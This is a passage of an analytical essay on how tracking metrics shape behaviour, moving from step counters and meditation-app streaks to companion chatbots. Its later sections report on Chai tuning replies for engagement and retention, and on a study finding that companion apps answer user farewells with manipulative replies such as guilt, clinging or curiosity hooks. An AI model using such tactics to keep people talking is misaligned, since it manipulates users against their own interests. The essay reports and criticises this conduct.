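Nguyen's concern extends beyond a few missed dinners to the way people ordinarily adjust their values in the light of experience. Someone might take up walking for her heart, find that she loves being alone for an hour, and begin to choose quieter routes. If she has adopted the tracker's version of fitness, she stops making such adjustments, because somebody else has already fixed what counts. A Fitbit owner, for example, has no say in how the device counts steps. Nguyen compares adopting such values to buying them "off the rack". He also likens it, in a passage that the writer Ian Leslie quotes, to accepting a software licence,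 where the user can take or refuse the whole package but can't edit the terms.

Someone can have a step target without being value-captured. Nguyen excludes people who use a metric as a proxy under their own reflective control, meaning that they choose it, watch how it works and change it when it no longer fits. For example, a walker who aims for 8,000 steps on weekdays but forgets about the target during a night at the opera is using it as a useful rule of thumb.

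Nguyen's 2026 book, *The Score: How to Stop Playing Someone Else's Game*, applies the idea to public life. *Our Gamified Lives* (Cooperman, 2026), an essay prompted by the book, applies it to doctors whose visits have time limits and teachers who teach to statewide tests. Cooperman contrasts a long Sunday walk in the country with a daily "rat's race around a deserted mall" to reach 10,000 steps. She had also been rushing through Duolingo at night to save a streak, until she noticed that it made her tense and switched to a calmer app. That app also kept a streak, and she couldn't turn off the display. Her annoyance suggests that she still had her own reasons for learning Spanish.

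### Ridge's reply

In *The Value of Value Capture*, the philosopher Michael Ridge (2021) argues that value capture, the replacement of subtle values with crude ones, can sometimes make a life go better. He accepts that trackers can also capture people in ways that leave them worse off, and gives the example of a person so keen on 10,000 steps that he stops making time for the gym, jogging or yoga.

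Ridge says that a value can be wrong by being inaccurate or by making life go worse for the person who holds it. These faults usually occur together, but he thinks a value can have one without the other when someone faces the same choice many times. Take a person who enjoys wine with dinner and has an unusually high risk of alcoholism. Any one glass is very unlikely to ruin her, so she can find a good reason to accept each one. But if each glass carried a 0.2% chance of ruining her, the total chance would reach 63% after 500 glasses. She would do better to believe that a drink is never worth the risk. This belief is false, since a few glasses a year would be pleasant and almost safe, but it protects her. An app that counts her sober days, hours and minutes can help her keep believing it.

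The argument works only if the drinker is somewhat impatient, which Ridge's description leaves out. He supposes that each glass is worth its risk, whatever she drinks on other days. If that were true when she considered her whole life, 500 glasses would also be worth their combined risk. Together they are a mistake only if some of them harmed her more than they benefited her, and she drank those because the pleasure came that evening and the harm years later. Richard Holton's smoker, whom Ridge quotes, reasons this way when he sets aside lung cancer as "all in the future". So the crude value is useful because it corrects for a weak will.

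A daily walk fits this version well, although Ridge does not apply his argument to it. Suppose a walk takes a man 1 unit of effort today and brings him 1.5 units of health later, but he counts future benefits at half their value. The benefit then seems worth 0.75 units, less than the effort, so he stays on the sofa, and tomorrow he will reason the same way. After a year he has avoided 365 units of effort and given up about 548 units of health. He would be better off believing that he must reach his step goal every day, even though that belief exaggerates the importance of any one day.

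Ridge also sees a danger in absolute rules. Some evidence suggests that people who believe one drink will make them an alcoholic binge after a single lapse, because they assume all is lost. He suggests the milder belief that a drink is never worth the risk. Silverman and Barasch's experiments on broken streaks point to a similar danger for step goals.

Ridge's paper defends simple metrics for people whose will is weak, but not for people whose values are still unformed, who would need something closer to Callard's proleptic reasons. Nguyen explicitly counts developing values among those at risk. For example, someone new to exercise might discover that she loves swimming, but a step target gives her no reason to try it.

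Nguyen and Ridge also disagree more about when apps are safe than about the apps themselves. In a 2020 passage that Ridge quotes, Nguyen praised Duolingo as a good use of game elements, on the grounds that learning a language is "a clear and simple target". The evidence suggests that fitness is less risky to turn into a game, although Nguyen's reasoning implies the opposite, since fitness includes strength, balance, stamina and feeling well. A step count rewards people for walking, while Duolingo's points rewarded people for replaying lessons they knew by heart. Even a crude measure of a complicated goal can do a lot of good if the two usually improve together. The simplicity of a goal helps little when the app measures something else.

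### Which walkers each of them describes

The man on the sofa is very like the people in BE ACTIVE, who were older, at risk of heart disease and walking about 5,000 steps a day, where the Lancet curve is still fairly steep. One participant told Ryu and colleagues that they hated exercising and even starting to exercise, but had kept forcing themselves to do it and had lost weight. Such a person had no rich practice of movement for a number to replace. Most of the BE ACTIVE participants had also kept some of the control that Nguyen asks for, since they had chosen their own goals.

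Nguyen's walker is already active. A woman like this might take 8,000 steps a day and go to yoga twice a week, then drop the yoga to reach 10,000 steps. For several outcomes, the benefits of more steps diminish before 8,000, so the extra 2,000 probably help her less than they would help someone sedentary. Her tracker shows a 25% improvement, but her step count doesn't reflect the loss of strength, flexibility and a class she enjoyed. BE ACTIVE excluded people like her. The claim that value capture is common among already active people rests on stories such as John and Shelley's, and trials of sedentary people are not evidence against it.

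The same person can also move from one group to the other. A target of 7,000 steps may get someone moving in January but keep her from trying a dance class by the following winter. A tracker that raised the target each time she met it would push her in the wrong direction. It could instead ask her every few months what else she would like to be able to do.

The effect of game elements also depends on whether people accept the game. *The Power and Pitfalls of Gamification* (Milkman, 2021) describes an experiment that gave a public award to randomly chosen new Wikipedia editors who had done good work. They were 20% more likely to contribute again the next month than equally good editors who received no award. A basketball-themed contest for several hundred salespeople did not raise sales on average, and those who thought it was nonsense felt worse about their jobs. Milkman concludes that game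 elements help people pursue goals they already have but can backfire when imposed on them. People who buy a tracker have usually accepted its game, but employees given a Fitbit through a company health scheme may not have.

### Rest days, illness and AI coaches

A daily step goal works worst on days when the user should rest. Someone with a fever or a sprained ankle should usually walk less, so a higher step count that day is a bad sign. In the BBC's *Just 7,000 steps a day could cut health risks, study says*, experts said that people should not worry much about a target when their activity is limited, and that people with arthritis, heart disease or chronic lung disease may find walking harder and still benefit from a lower count. Even 7,000 steps is a lot for many people. *Boosting Physical Activity Among Individuals With Low Engagement Through Double-Point Incentives* reports that more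 than half of the 50,145 participants in a Seoul city programme had been reaching that number on fewer than three days a week.

The BE ACTIVE game allowed for some rest. A player needed 40 of the 70 weekly points to move up, so she could miss three days and still advance. Every eight weeks, players in the two lowest levels returned to the middle level and could change their goals. The payments were harsher, because a day in bed with flu cost $2 like any other missed day. The trial's data are also of little use for studying rest. Its analysts treated any day under 1,000 steps as missing and filled in an estimate, presumably because the Fitbit was probably off. The same rule would have replaced a real day in bed with an estimate.

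Apple designed its activity rings to be closed every day, and for years users who missed a day because of illness lost their streaks. In 2024 it began letting people pause their rings for a day or for weeks without losing an award streak, and set different goals for different days of the week. Unlike a Duolingo streak freeze, which excuses a missed day without changing the daily goal, a lower goal on Sundays lets users plan for rest. Users still have to decide to pause, though, and those who have come to treat closing the rings as the goal itself are the least likely to do so.

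A coach that could tell a tired user to stay at home would solve part of this problem, and several companies now sell AI coaches. In 2023 Whoop, which sells a tracker by subscription, launched a chatbot coach built on an OpenAI model. In 2025 Google began previewing a coach for Fitbit users, built on its Gemini models. These coaches can discuss a user's sleep, heart rate and past workouts, and can change a plan when the user reports an injury. Google has described grading its coach's answers for safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization. Those are sensible standards for a single answer, but they don't show whether Google chooses between versions of the coach by looking, after six months, at users' fitness, their activity or the share who renew.

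The metric a coach is tuned on would affect its advice. Suppose a runner reports that her shin has hurt for a week. A coach tuned to raise daily activity might suggest a long walk instead of a run. One tuned to bring her back to the app might offer to check on the shin every morning. One tuned on how well she is running in six months might tell her to take two weeks off and leave the tracker at home. A reviewer who graded each answer separately could reasonably call all three helpful.

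## Streaks and reminders in meditation apps

A step counter records walking, but a phone lying beside a meditator can record only when a session started and how long it ran. A user who spends a ten-minute session planning dinner produces the same data as one who keeps noticing that their mind has wandered and returning to their breath.

Streaks also suit meditation less well than they suit walking. Many traditions teach people to strive less and stop judging themselves, but a streak gives them a number to strive for and judge themselves by. For *From Ancient Contemplative Practice to the App Store* (2020), Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues interviewed 15 American mindfulness teachers from therapeutic, Buddhist and yogic traditions and showed them mock-ups of features from existing apps. One teacher imagined being on day three and thinking about another student's 37 straight days instead of paying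 attention to the meditation. Teachers call this the "comparing mind". Some thought that comparing people's activity might work in a fitness or language app, but that in meditation it contradicts what the student is trying to learn.

The teachers disagreed about whether streaks, points and badges would help people form a habit. Some expected a useful push at the start, and others feared that people would lose their own interest in the practice. Both groups could be right about different students. Worrying about a streak also interrupts meditation itself, whereas someone learning Spanish on Duolingo can worry about her streak and still be practising.

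How much this matters depends on what the user wants. Lukoff and colleagues also coded the store descriptions of 370 Android apps that mentioned mindfulness. They found that 48% promised less stress or anxiety and 47% promised relaxation, but only 14% promised compassion. A user who wants to fall asleep faster can tell within a few weeks whether an app is helping. Callard would call this self-cultivation, because the user already knows what she wants. The Buddhist teachers hoped for something closer to aspiration, in which students gradually change how they see themselves and treat other people. They didn't object to relaxation, but worried that newcomers would mistake it for the whole practice.

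### What the apps count

Companies explain their streaks on their help pages, including Headspace's *How does the run streak feature work*, Calm's *How to Restore a Broken Streak (Manual History)* and Insight Timer's *Can I customize my stats in the app*. Among smaller apps, Ten Percent Happier's *Mindful Days Statistics in Your App Profile* describes a gentler streak, as does the Christian meditation app Abide. *Understanding Streaks* explains the streaks in Finch, a self-care app that isn't mainly for meditation.

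| App | What extends the streak | What softens it |
|---|---|---|
| Headspace | A meditation, but not sleep or focus audio | Users can hide it |
| Calm | A meditation or a Sleep Story, but not music | Users can add a missed session by hand |
| Insight Timer | Meditation, plus other activities that subscribers can choose, such as sleep tracks or journal entries | Subscribers can hide the counter on the home screen |
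| Ten Percent Happier | A meditation of at least one minute | The default streak counts weeks |
| Abide | Listening to the app's content | After five days, a streak survives up to three missed days |
| Finch | Opening the app | Users can repair or pause it |

These streaks measure different things. A long streak on Calm may mostly record nights when someone fell asleep to a story. Lukoff and colleagues cite a report that around half of Calm's users mainly used it for sleep. A Finch user can keep a streak without doing any self-care exercises.

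Headspace is stricter about content, but its timing rules have odd effects. The streak grows by one when a user meditates within 24 hours of her last session, and sessions less than eight hours apart count as one. A user who meditates daily at 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. therefore adds two to her streak each day. A user who meditates at 7 a.m. on Monday and 9 a.m. on Tuesday risks losing her streak despite practising on both days.

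Insight Timer also awards stars for milestones. According to its *How Do Milestones Work?*, a user earns one milestone for seven consecutive days of meditation or for 50 non-consecutive days, and a blue star requires 100 milestones. Someone who meditates daily can earn it in 700 days, but someone who rests every Sunday never completes seven days in a row and so needs 5,000 days of practice, which takes 16 years. Insight Timer does reward irregular practice, but it values a day within an unbroken week about seven times as highly. It also sends users a "Streak Saver" alert when they are about to lose a streak, much like Duolingo's, though it explains how to turn the alert off.

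Headspace has published a defence of its streak, written by someone who trained as a Buddhist monk. He traces the idea to Himalayan monks, who committed to a fixed amount of time for each meditation exercise and used runs of days to keep to it. He has heard of people crying when they accidentally lost a streak, and of others who were furious at seeing a zero after skipping a day on purpose. He advises people to use the streak if it motivates them, ignore it if it doesn't, and notice how they relate to it either way.

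One Headspace member who was approaching a 1,500-day streak worried that he was becoming fixated on the number, so he deliberately missed a day and resumed the next. Unlike Nguyen's captured walkers, he evidently still had control over the metric. The Headspace essay presents his freedom as admirable but doesn't recommend that others do the same. It says that losing a streak doesn't take away any of the benefits of meditation.

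The monastery comparison is only partly convincing. A monk has teachers who know him and can tell him when he has become attached to his schedule, while an app user gets a streak count without such a teacher. Headspace's advice to watch one's own reaction is a sensible substitute, but it is hardest for beginners to follow because they have had the least practice.

Ten Percent Happier's streak counts weeks by default, as Peloton's can, which is a more substantial change than letting users hide the number. The company speaks of a "daily-ish" habit, though users can tap to see a daily streak instead. They couldn't turn off the screens that track their sessions, and the company invited anyone who disliked those screens to register a vote by email. Declutter The Mind's *Streaks & Stats* offers a button that hides every number, on the grounds that tracking helps some people and "bothers others".

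### How quickly people leave

Most people who install a mental health app soon stop using it. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) used data on 93 popular Android apps from an independent panel rather than developers' own figures. For the 59 apps with retention data, the median share of new users who opened the app the next day was 69%. By day 15 it was 3.9%, and by day 30 it was 3.3%. Meditation apps did slightly better, at 4.7% on day 30.

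These figures include only people who opened the app on the day measured. Someone who meditates every Sunday would appear in the day-30 figure only if day 30 fell on a Sunday. More than 4.7% of users were therefore probably still meditating with the apps occasionally, but the decline is very steep even so.

Later publications report similar findings, though they partly rely on the same data. *Operationalizing Engagement With an Interpretation Bias Smartphone App Intervention* (2022) cites a review of more than 100,000 health app users, who stayed for an average of 5.5 days. *Examining the Dose-Response Effects of Mindfulness Meditation Interventions on Well-Being* (Bowles, Burger and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 90% of users who quit meditation apps within the first four weeks do so in the first seven days.

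This timing limits how much a streak can help. Duolingo's Shuttleworth said that users become reluctant to lose a streak once it is about a week old. By then, most of the people who will give up meditating in the first month have already done so. A streak may help retain the remaining users, who needed it least.

### Whether more practice helps more

*App-based mindfulness meditation reduces stress in novice meditators* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which researchers asked beginners to use Headspace for ten minutes a day over eight weeks. The beginners' stress fell, but the trial doesn't show whether people who already use the app would benefit from using it more.

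*Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2025) examined whether greater use was linked to greater improvement in randomized trials of apps for depression and anxiety, most of which used cognitive behavioural therapy rather than meditation. Across 13 trials, people who used an app more improved slightly more. The correlation was 0.16, which means that use accounted for under 3% of the variation in improvement. If both measures followed a normal distribution, about 55% of the heavier half of users would improve more than the median user, compared with 45% of the lighter half.

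The type of use may matter. Results had a correlation of 0.19 with the number of activities people completed and 0.11 with the number of days they used the app, the measure closest to a streak. But the second figure comes from only two trials, and its confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.37, so using the app on more days could plausibly go with slightly worse results or clearly better ones.

These correlations also don't show that use caused the improvement. The trials randomly assigned who got an app, but those people chose how much to use it. Suppose 100 people try an app that does nothing. After a week, 50 happen to feel better, and 40 of them keep using it, compared with only 15 of the other 50. Among the 55 who continue, 73% feel better, compared with 22% of the 45 who quit. Continued use would appear to help, even though people were more likely to continue because they already felt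 better. The bias can also hide a real benefit, since people may meditate most in the weeks when they are most anxious.

Researchers can avoid both problems by randomly assigning people to longer or shorter sessions. Bowles and colleagues found four experiments that had done so, with sessions of 5 to 30 minutes and up to two weeks of daily practice. Most detected no difference in mental health or wellbeing. In one small trial (*The effect of ten versus twenty minutes of mindfulness meditation*, 2023), 71 people did four 5-minute sessions, four 20-minute sessions, or neither, over two weeks. The short-session group reported greater improvements than the long-session group.

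Two weeks may be too short for a difference to appear. Bowles and colleagues therefore designed a larger trial with at least 688 adults, who would meditate for 4, 10, 20 or 30 minutes a day for four weeks. They predicted that longer sessions would increase wellbeing more but that fewer people would keep them up. If both predictions are right, a company that picks the session length with the best retention will make sessions too short for people willing to meditate longer. Only people who take part on at least four days of a preliminary week can enter the trial, so it will provide little evidence about the many who quit during that week.

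Another possibility is that most of a session's benefit lasts only for that day. In *The daily dose response hypothesis of mindfulness meditation*, 82 beginners repeatedly reported how they felt during a 21-day programme. On days when they practised more, they were more mindful and in a slightly better mood. The researchers found no effect on the following day, and people who had practised more in total were no better off at the end. Participants chose how much to practise, so a good day may have led to more meditation. But if the pattern is right, it partly supports streaks, because a short session every day would be worth having, although day 300 would be worth no more than day 3. It gives less support to a running total of minutes, which Headspace, Ten Percent Happier and others also display.

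More practice may harm some people. Lukoff and colleagues cite research on distressing and sometimes disabling experiences during meditation, yet only 2% of the apps they reviewed mentioned any adverse effect or warning in their store descriptions. One of the teachers they interviewed messaged students the day after troubling thoughts had come up in class. If an app user stops meditating because of such thoughts, her streak ends, and she may get an alert urging her to save it.

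### What reminders change

Reminders make people more likely to open apps. The clearest evidence comes from Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) randomly decided at eight each evening whether each of 350 new users would get a notification. Users were 3.5 times as likely to open the app in the next hour if they got one. The effect did not fade significantly over 30 days.

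The researchers also assigned 98 people to receive no notifications and 121 to receive the app's standard daily reminder. There was no statistically significant difference between these groups and the random-schedule group in how long people kept using the app, on average. The trial had recruited fewer than 600 of the 2,000 people it needed, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, a company that looked only at the hour after each notification would see a large effect that might not appear over the month.

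Bell and colleagues counted any opening of the app as engagement and did not report whether people drank less. Another trial, *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (2026), measured both app use and behaviour in people with high blood pressure. Each tailored notification was meant to change behaviour when it arrived. The notifications increased use of the app, but they did not increase physical activity in the short term or reduce salt intake. It is possible, as the researchers suggest, that the extra use contributed to improvements they saw over a longer period.

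Reminders could work better for meditation than for changing drinking or salt intake, because meditation takes place inside the app. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (2020) describes a trial design that could test this, in which researchers varied the notifications that young doctors received from week to week and asked them about their mood every day. A meditation company could vary its streak alerts in the same way and see whether people felt better in the weeks with alerts or just opened the app more.

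Developers can reply, as von Ahn does for Duolingo, that an app can't help people who don't open it. Bell and colleagues likewise warn that people who abandon an app soon after downloading it are unlikely to change their behaviour. As with Duolingo, this argument justifies reminding beginners more than it justifies sending a streak alert to someone who has meditated for a year, especially when there is so little evidence that additional practice helps.

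The developer voboda, who made a small app called One Line For Your Mind, added a notification that the next session was ready, then removed it because it felt wrong. voboda reasoned that people would return on their own terms if the app was worth using. The app also has no streak, and it tells users when they have done enough. voboda reports that 3% to 4% of people who found the app through social media kept coming back, about four times the share for bigger meditation apps. That comparison is doubtful, because voboda gives no time period and Baumel and colleagues found a median of 4.7% for meditation apps after a month. Still, the app's retention suggests that a developer can leave out streaks and reminders without losing every user.

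A teacher interviewed by Lukoff and colleagues described a different use for reminders. These "meditative markers" would gently prompt people to pay attention during ordinary activities such as brushing their teeth. If such a prompt works, the user puts down her phone and attends to the activity, so a company that judged notifications by how many people opened the app would count it as a failure.

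### The user who learns to meditate and leaves

The meditation teachers in Lukoff and colleagues' study used music and spoken guidance to help nervous beginners, then cut back on both because they wanted students to be able to sit alone. One teacher compared apps to training wheels that never come off, leaving people able to meditate only with their phone. Lukoff and colleagues recommend that apps move experienced users from guided recordings to a plain timer, and eventually to meditating without the app.

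Someone who completes that process has got what the app promised, but in the retention figures she looks the same as someone who got bored on the second day. Baumel and colleagues suggest this may be why almost nobody was still opening breathing apps after 30 days. A breathing exercise takes a few minutes to learn, and people may have left because they had learned it. The researchers doubt that the same explanation fits meditation apps, which often consist of recordings for repeated use and do less to teach a skill people could use without the app. If they are right, the somewhat better retention of meditation apps may be partly due to poorer teaching.

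The typical app loses over nine tenths of its users within two weeks, and most of them have probably not learned to meditate. But even a small number who have learned can change which design is better. Suppose 1,000 people install an app with fully guided sessions, and a year later 30 still use it and 20 meditate without it. With a second version that slowly removes the guidance, 20 still use it and 60 meditate without it. The second version has 80 people meditating instead of 50, but its retention is 2% instead of 3%. A company that compared the two by retention or by subscription income would choose the first.

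The apps' statistics barely account for someone who meditates without them. Calm's users can add sessions by hand, and Ten Percent Happier can import them from Apple's health app, but people have to keep the app to see those sessions credited. Headspace, Calm and Insight Timer explain how to extend, repair or hide a streak, but none describes a way to finish one. Even the Headspace member who gave up a streak of nearly 1,500 days missed only one day before returning to the app. To count departures as successes, a company would have to contact people some months after they cancelled and ask whether they still meditated. Lukoff and colleagues acknowledge that companies under pressure to keep their users have little reason to help them leave, and admit that they have no tidy solution.

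AI guides could make it easier or harder for users to leave an app. Headspace has one called Ebb, a chatbot that users can talk to about how they feel. There is little published evidence on chatbots within such apps. Only two of the 28 trials that Linardon and colleagues reviewed included one, and fewer than 40 people in each trial were given the app. In the first, people with depression who completed more activities improved more. In the second, neither the time people spent on the app nor the number of days they used it was significantly related to their panic symptoms.

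Unlike a library of recordings, a chatbot could ask a user what happened while she was meditating. If her answers showed that she no longer needed spoken guidance, it might suggest ten minutes of silence, then a week without the app. But if the company had tuned it to bring her back the next day, it would be more likely to suggest another guided session.

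## Companion chatbots: Chai's engagement reward and Replika's promise of growth

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail how Chai Research tuned the chatbots in its companion app, Chai, to bring people back. Users of the app talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The paper argues that such chatbots are meant to engage and entertain, so the company was measuring roughly what it offered. Replika, an older companion app, promises better mental health and self-knowledge, but its developer has published much less about how it trains the chatbot.

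### How Chai chose its replies

Chai started with GPT-J 6B, an open language model, and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made the chatbot bland. To learn which replies people found engaging, the researchers took their labels from what users did in the app, because paying people to rank replies is slow and expensive.

One signal was whether the user kept talking. Chai marked the last replies in a conversation as failures and all earlier ones as successes, and got the best results when it marked the last two as failures. Another signal was whether the user pressed the retry button, which asks the chatbot for a different reply. If so, the original reply counted as a failure. The app also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars.

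Chai used these labels to train a reward model, a small language model that takes the end of a conversation and a proposed reply and estimates the chance that the reply will earn a good label. The dataset contained 50 million partial conversations. Using ten times as much data increased the gain in conversation length by about 11 percentage points, while using a reward model ten times as large increased it by 5.

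When a user sent a message, the chatbot generated four possible replies, the reward model scored each one, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-N sampling, leaves the chatbot itself unchanged.

The first signal is biased against replies that tend to send people off to do something else, which matters for anyone hoping to be helped. Suppose a man tells a character that he has been avoiding his sister since an argument. The character suggests that he ring her, so he closes the app and calls. Chai would record that reply as a failure, just like one that bored him. If he had stayed to complain about his sister for another twenty messages, the reply would have counted as a success. Most conversations end for unrelated reasons, such as a train arriving, and those largely cancel out over millions of conversations, but replies that tend to prompt people to leave will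 still get consistently lower scores.

Choosing among four replies also limits how far the reward can change what users see. If the chatbot produces a clinging reply once in 100 tries, at least one of the four candidates will be clinging about 3.9% of the time. The app cannot send such replies more often than that, however highly the reward model scores them. With 16 candidates, the limit would be about 15%. Chai tested 16 and found that conversations were nearly 14% longer than with four, but it kept four because generating more replies cost more. Slower replies also shortened conversations, by 3% for one extra second of delay.

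### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai first tested each reward model for about 12 hours to see whether it lengthened conversations. If a model beat the previous best, the company ran a longer A/B test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group, and tracked how many kept using the app over the next 30 days. One such test compared three versions of a chatbot, each using a different reward model, with the same chatbot without one.

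| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, and Chai did not publish the underlying retention rates. If 10% of users had stayed with the plain chatbot, about 13% would have stayed with the best reward model. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 percentage points, so the second and third models may have worked equally well.

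The model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so a company choosing among the three by conversation length would have picked the worst one for keeping customers. The reason for the difference in retention is unclear. Avoiding retries may have made the replies better, but that wouldn't explain the difference, since all three models reduced retries by a similar amount, between 8% and 9%.

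The paper's abstract reports a gain in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest gain in its results is about 54%, part of which came from switching to a different chatbot. Reward models trained on star ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%. These ratings were the only signal in which users stated an opinion, but 84% of them were four stars, so they did little to distinguish good replies from mediocre ones.

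Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users benefited or ask them whether they felt less lonely, slept better or saw more of their friends. Retention is a reasonable measure for a television series or an app that only entertains people. It is a weaker measure for a character acting as a mentor, whose advice went through the same selection as the jokes of a character meant to entertain.

### Chai since 2023

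Best-of-four selection with GPT-J is now outdated. In *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), Chai combined three chatbots that each used a reward model, and again compared systems by engagement and retention over 30 days. The company later summarized the result as a 30% improvement in retention.

Chai Research's *AI Post Training* reports that the company now uses reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the chatbot itself so that it produces high-scoring replies more often. The page names three algorithms (GRPO, GSPO and DAPO) and a base model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, over 250 times as many as GPT-J. Reinforcement learning removes the limit of best-of-four selection, so a clinging reply that the chatbot at first produced once in 100 tries could become its usual reply if the reward favoured it.

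Chai has not said what it rewards in this latest training. The same page advertises a talk by one of its researchers about "optimizing for user retention", and Chai Research's *Applied Research* says that only better AI increases "metrics such as monetization and engagement". Retention probably still plays a large part, but the exact reward may differ considerably from the one in 2023. A company announcement, WBOC's *Chai AI Research, 5,000+ GPU Cluster and Regulatory Compliance*, also describes two safeguards: software that detects signs of suicide or self-harm, and a rule restricting the app to adults. Neither affects which replies an adult gets in ordinary conversation, such as when he complains about his sister.

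Larger companies also try to make their characters engaging. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta refined its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 generations.

Every chatbot reply costs money to generate, so more conversation does not always increase a company's profit. Character.ai, a rival of Chai's, filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) pointed to computing costs that rise with each conversation. A company funded by subscriptions profits most from people who keep paying but talk little, while one funded by advertising has more reason to prolong each conversation. Predicting how a company's chatbot will behave therefore requires knowing which engagement metric the company optimizes.

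### What Replika promises, and what it trains on

Luka launched Replika in 2017, and the app has had more than 42 million users. Its help page invites people to "Get to know yourself better with every conversation!" and offers help with coping skills, anxiety and stress. Replika also tells them to "Improve your overall mental well-being with your Replika!" Users can choose whether the chatbot acts as a friend, mentor, girlfriend or boyfriend.

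Some of this, such as learning to manage stress, is self-cultivation in Callard's sense. Someone who hopes to understand herself, or to become able to be close to people, is more like an aspirant. Replika also says the app is meant to complement real-life relationships, not replace them.

Less is known about how Replika chooses its replies. The company says they come from a combination of its own language models, other companies' models and scripted dialogue. Users can give a reply a thumbs up or down, and Replika says it uses these votes to fine-tune its model. During a session, the app also asks, "How does this conversation make you feel?" Users can answer happy, neutral or sad, and the company monitors the combined answers to improve conversations. These descriptions neither mention training on time spent or retention nor rule it out, so it isn't safe to assume that Replika was trained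 the way Chai was.

Training on approval avoids one fault of Chai's first signal, because a user can give a thumbs up to a reply that ends the conversation, such as advice to get some sleep before an interview. The man who rang his sister could have approved of the suggestion before he closed the app, but he would not yet have known how the call would go. A reply suggesting that he was partly to blame might have helped him more but earned a thumbs down. One reviewer on Apple's App Store complained that after several updates a paid Replika "agrees to all I say". This is only one complaint, and the votes may not be the cause.

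The question about feelings comes closer to measuring wellbeing than anything in Chai's 2023 tests, but it covers only how the user feels at the time. Someone may feel happy after talking to the chatbot instead of going to a party she was nervous about, while a conversation that helps her see why she avoids parties may leave her sad.

A company can also design the character itself to encourage engagement, however it trains the model. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, explains that a Replika's mood depends on what the user says, how often the user talks to it, and how many gifts or coins the user gives it. The gifts and coins are in-app purchases. A user who stays away may find that the companion's mood has changed. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a friend could find that much harder to ignore than a lost Duolingo streak.

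### Replies to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined three sets of conversations and found that between 11% and 23% contained a farewell. The share passed half in some of the longest conversations. The app can use a farewell to detect that the user is about to leave and send one more message before they do.

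The researchers tested how six companion apps respond to farewells. No users took part, although the paper's abstract refers to real farewells. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote four friendly messages to the companion, and the researchers then sent a standard farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They judged the reply emotionally manipulative in 118 conversations for PolyBuzz, 114 for Talkie, 62 for Replika, 53 for Character.ai, 27 for Chai and none for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

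Across the first five apps, 37% of replies were manipulative, or 31% if Flourish is included. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer without the user, demanded an answer, or hinted at something worth staying for. About one in eight of the manipulative replies described holding the user back, for example by grabbing an arm.

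These counts do not match what is known about how the apps were trained. Chai had published a method for rewarding replies that kept people talking, yet it had the fewest manipulative replies of the five commercial apps. Replika, which describes training on votes, had more than twice as many. The comparison is rough because the researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. Some of those characters may have been written as jealous lovers. A chatbot can also learn clinging behaviour from romantic fiction without any engagement reward. The audit therefore measures how often these apps produced manipulative replies but does not identify the cause.

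Flourish at least shows that a companion can let people leave. It tried to keep them in none of 200 conversations, so its true rate in conversations like these is probably below 1.5%. It differed from the others in several ways, including its purpose, its legal form and its lack of paid extras at the time, so it is unclear which of these mattered.

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot named Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a short exchange that ended in one of these ways and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The plain reply in that experiment was a more neutral "Okay. That's all for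 now".

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further time | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| There is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Leaving already? | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Pleading that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

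The promise of one more thing kept people talking longest by making them curious. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. Those who received it were more curious than people who got a plain goodbye, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing the conversation any more than the others did.

The extra time was at most about 80 seconds compared with a plain goodbye, and the participants were paid and meeting the chatbot for the first time. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. About 75% of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, as though they might offend the chatbot.

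The last column matters more for how companies will behave. The pleading and arm-grabbing replies made people much more inclined to quit, so a company that tracked long-term retention would have a reason to remove them. The curiosity hook kept people longest and did not have this effect. Duolingo limits its notifications because annoyed users stop responding, and by the same reasoning a companion company would keep the hook.

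Under Chai's 2023 labels, a reply counted as a success if the user went on to send at least two more messages, and people who got the hook sent 3.6 on average. A reward model trained on enough conversations could learn to favour such replies without anyone at the company intending it. Chai's low count in the audit suggests that this had not happened to any great extent, or that other parts of its training counteracted it.

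### A model trained on simulated approval

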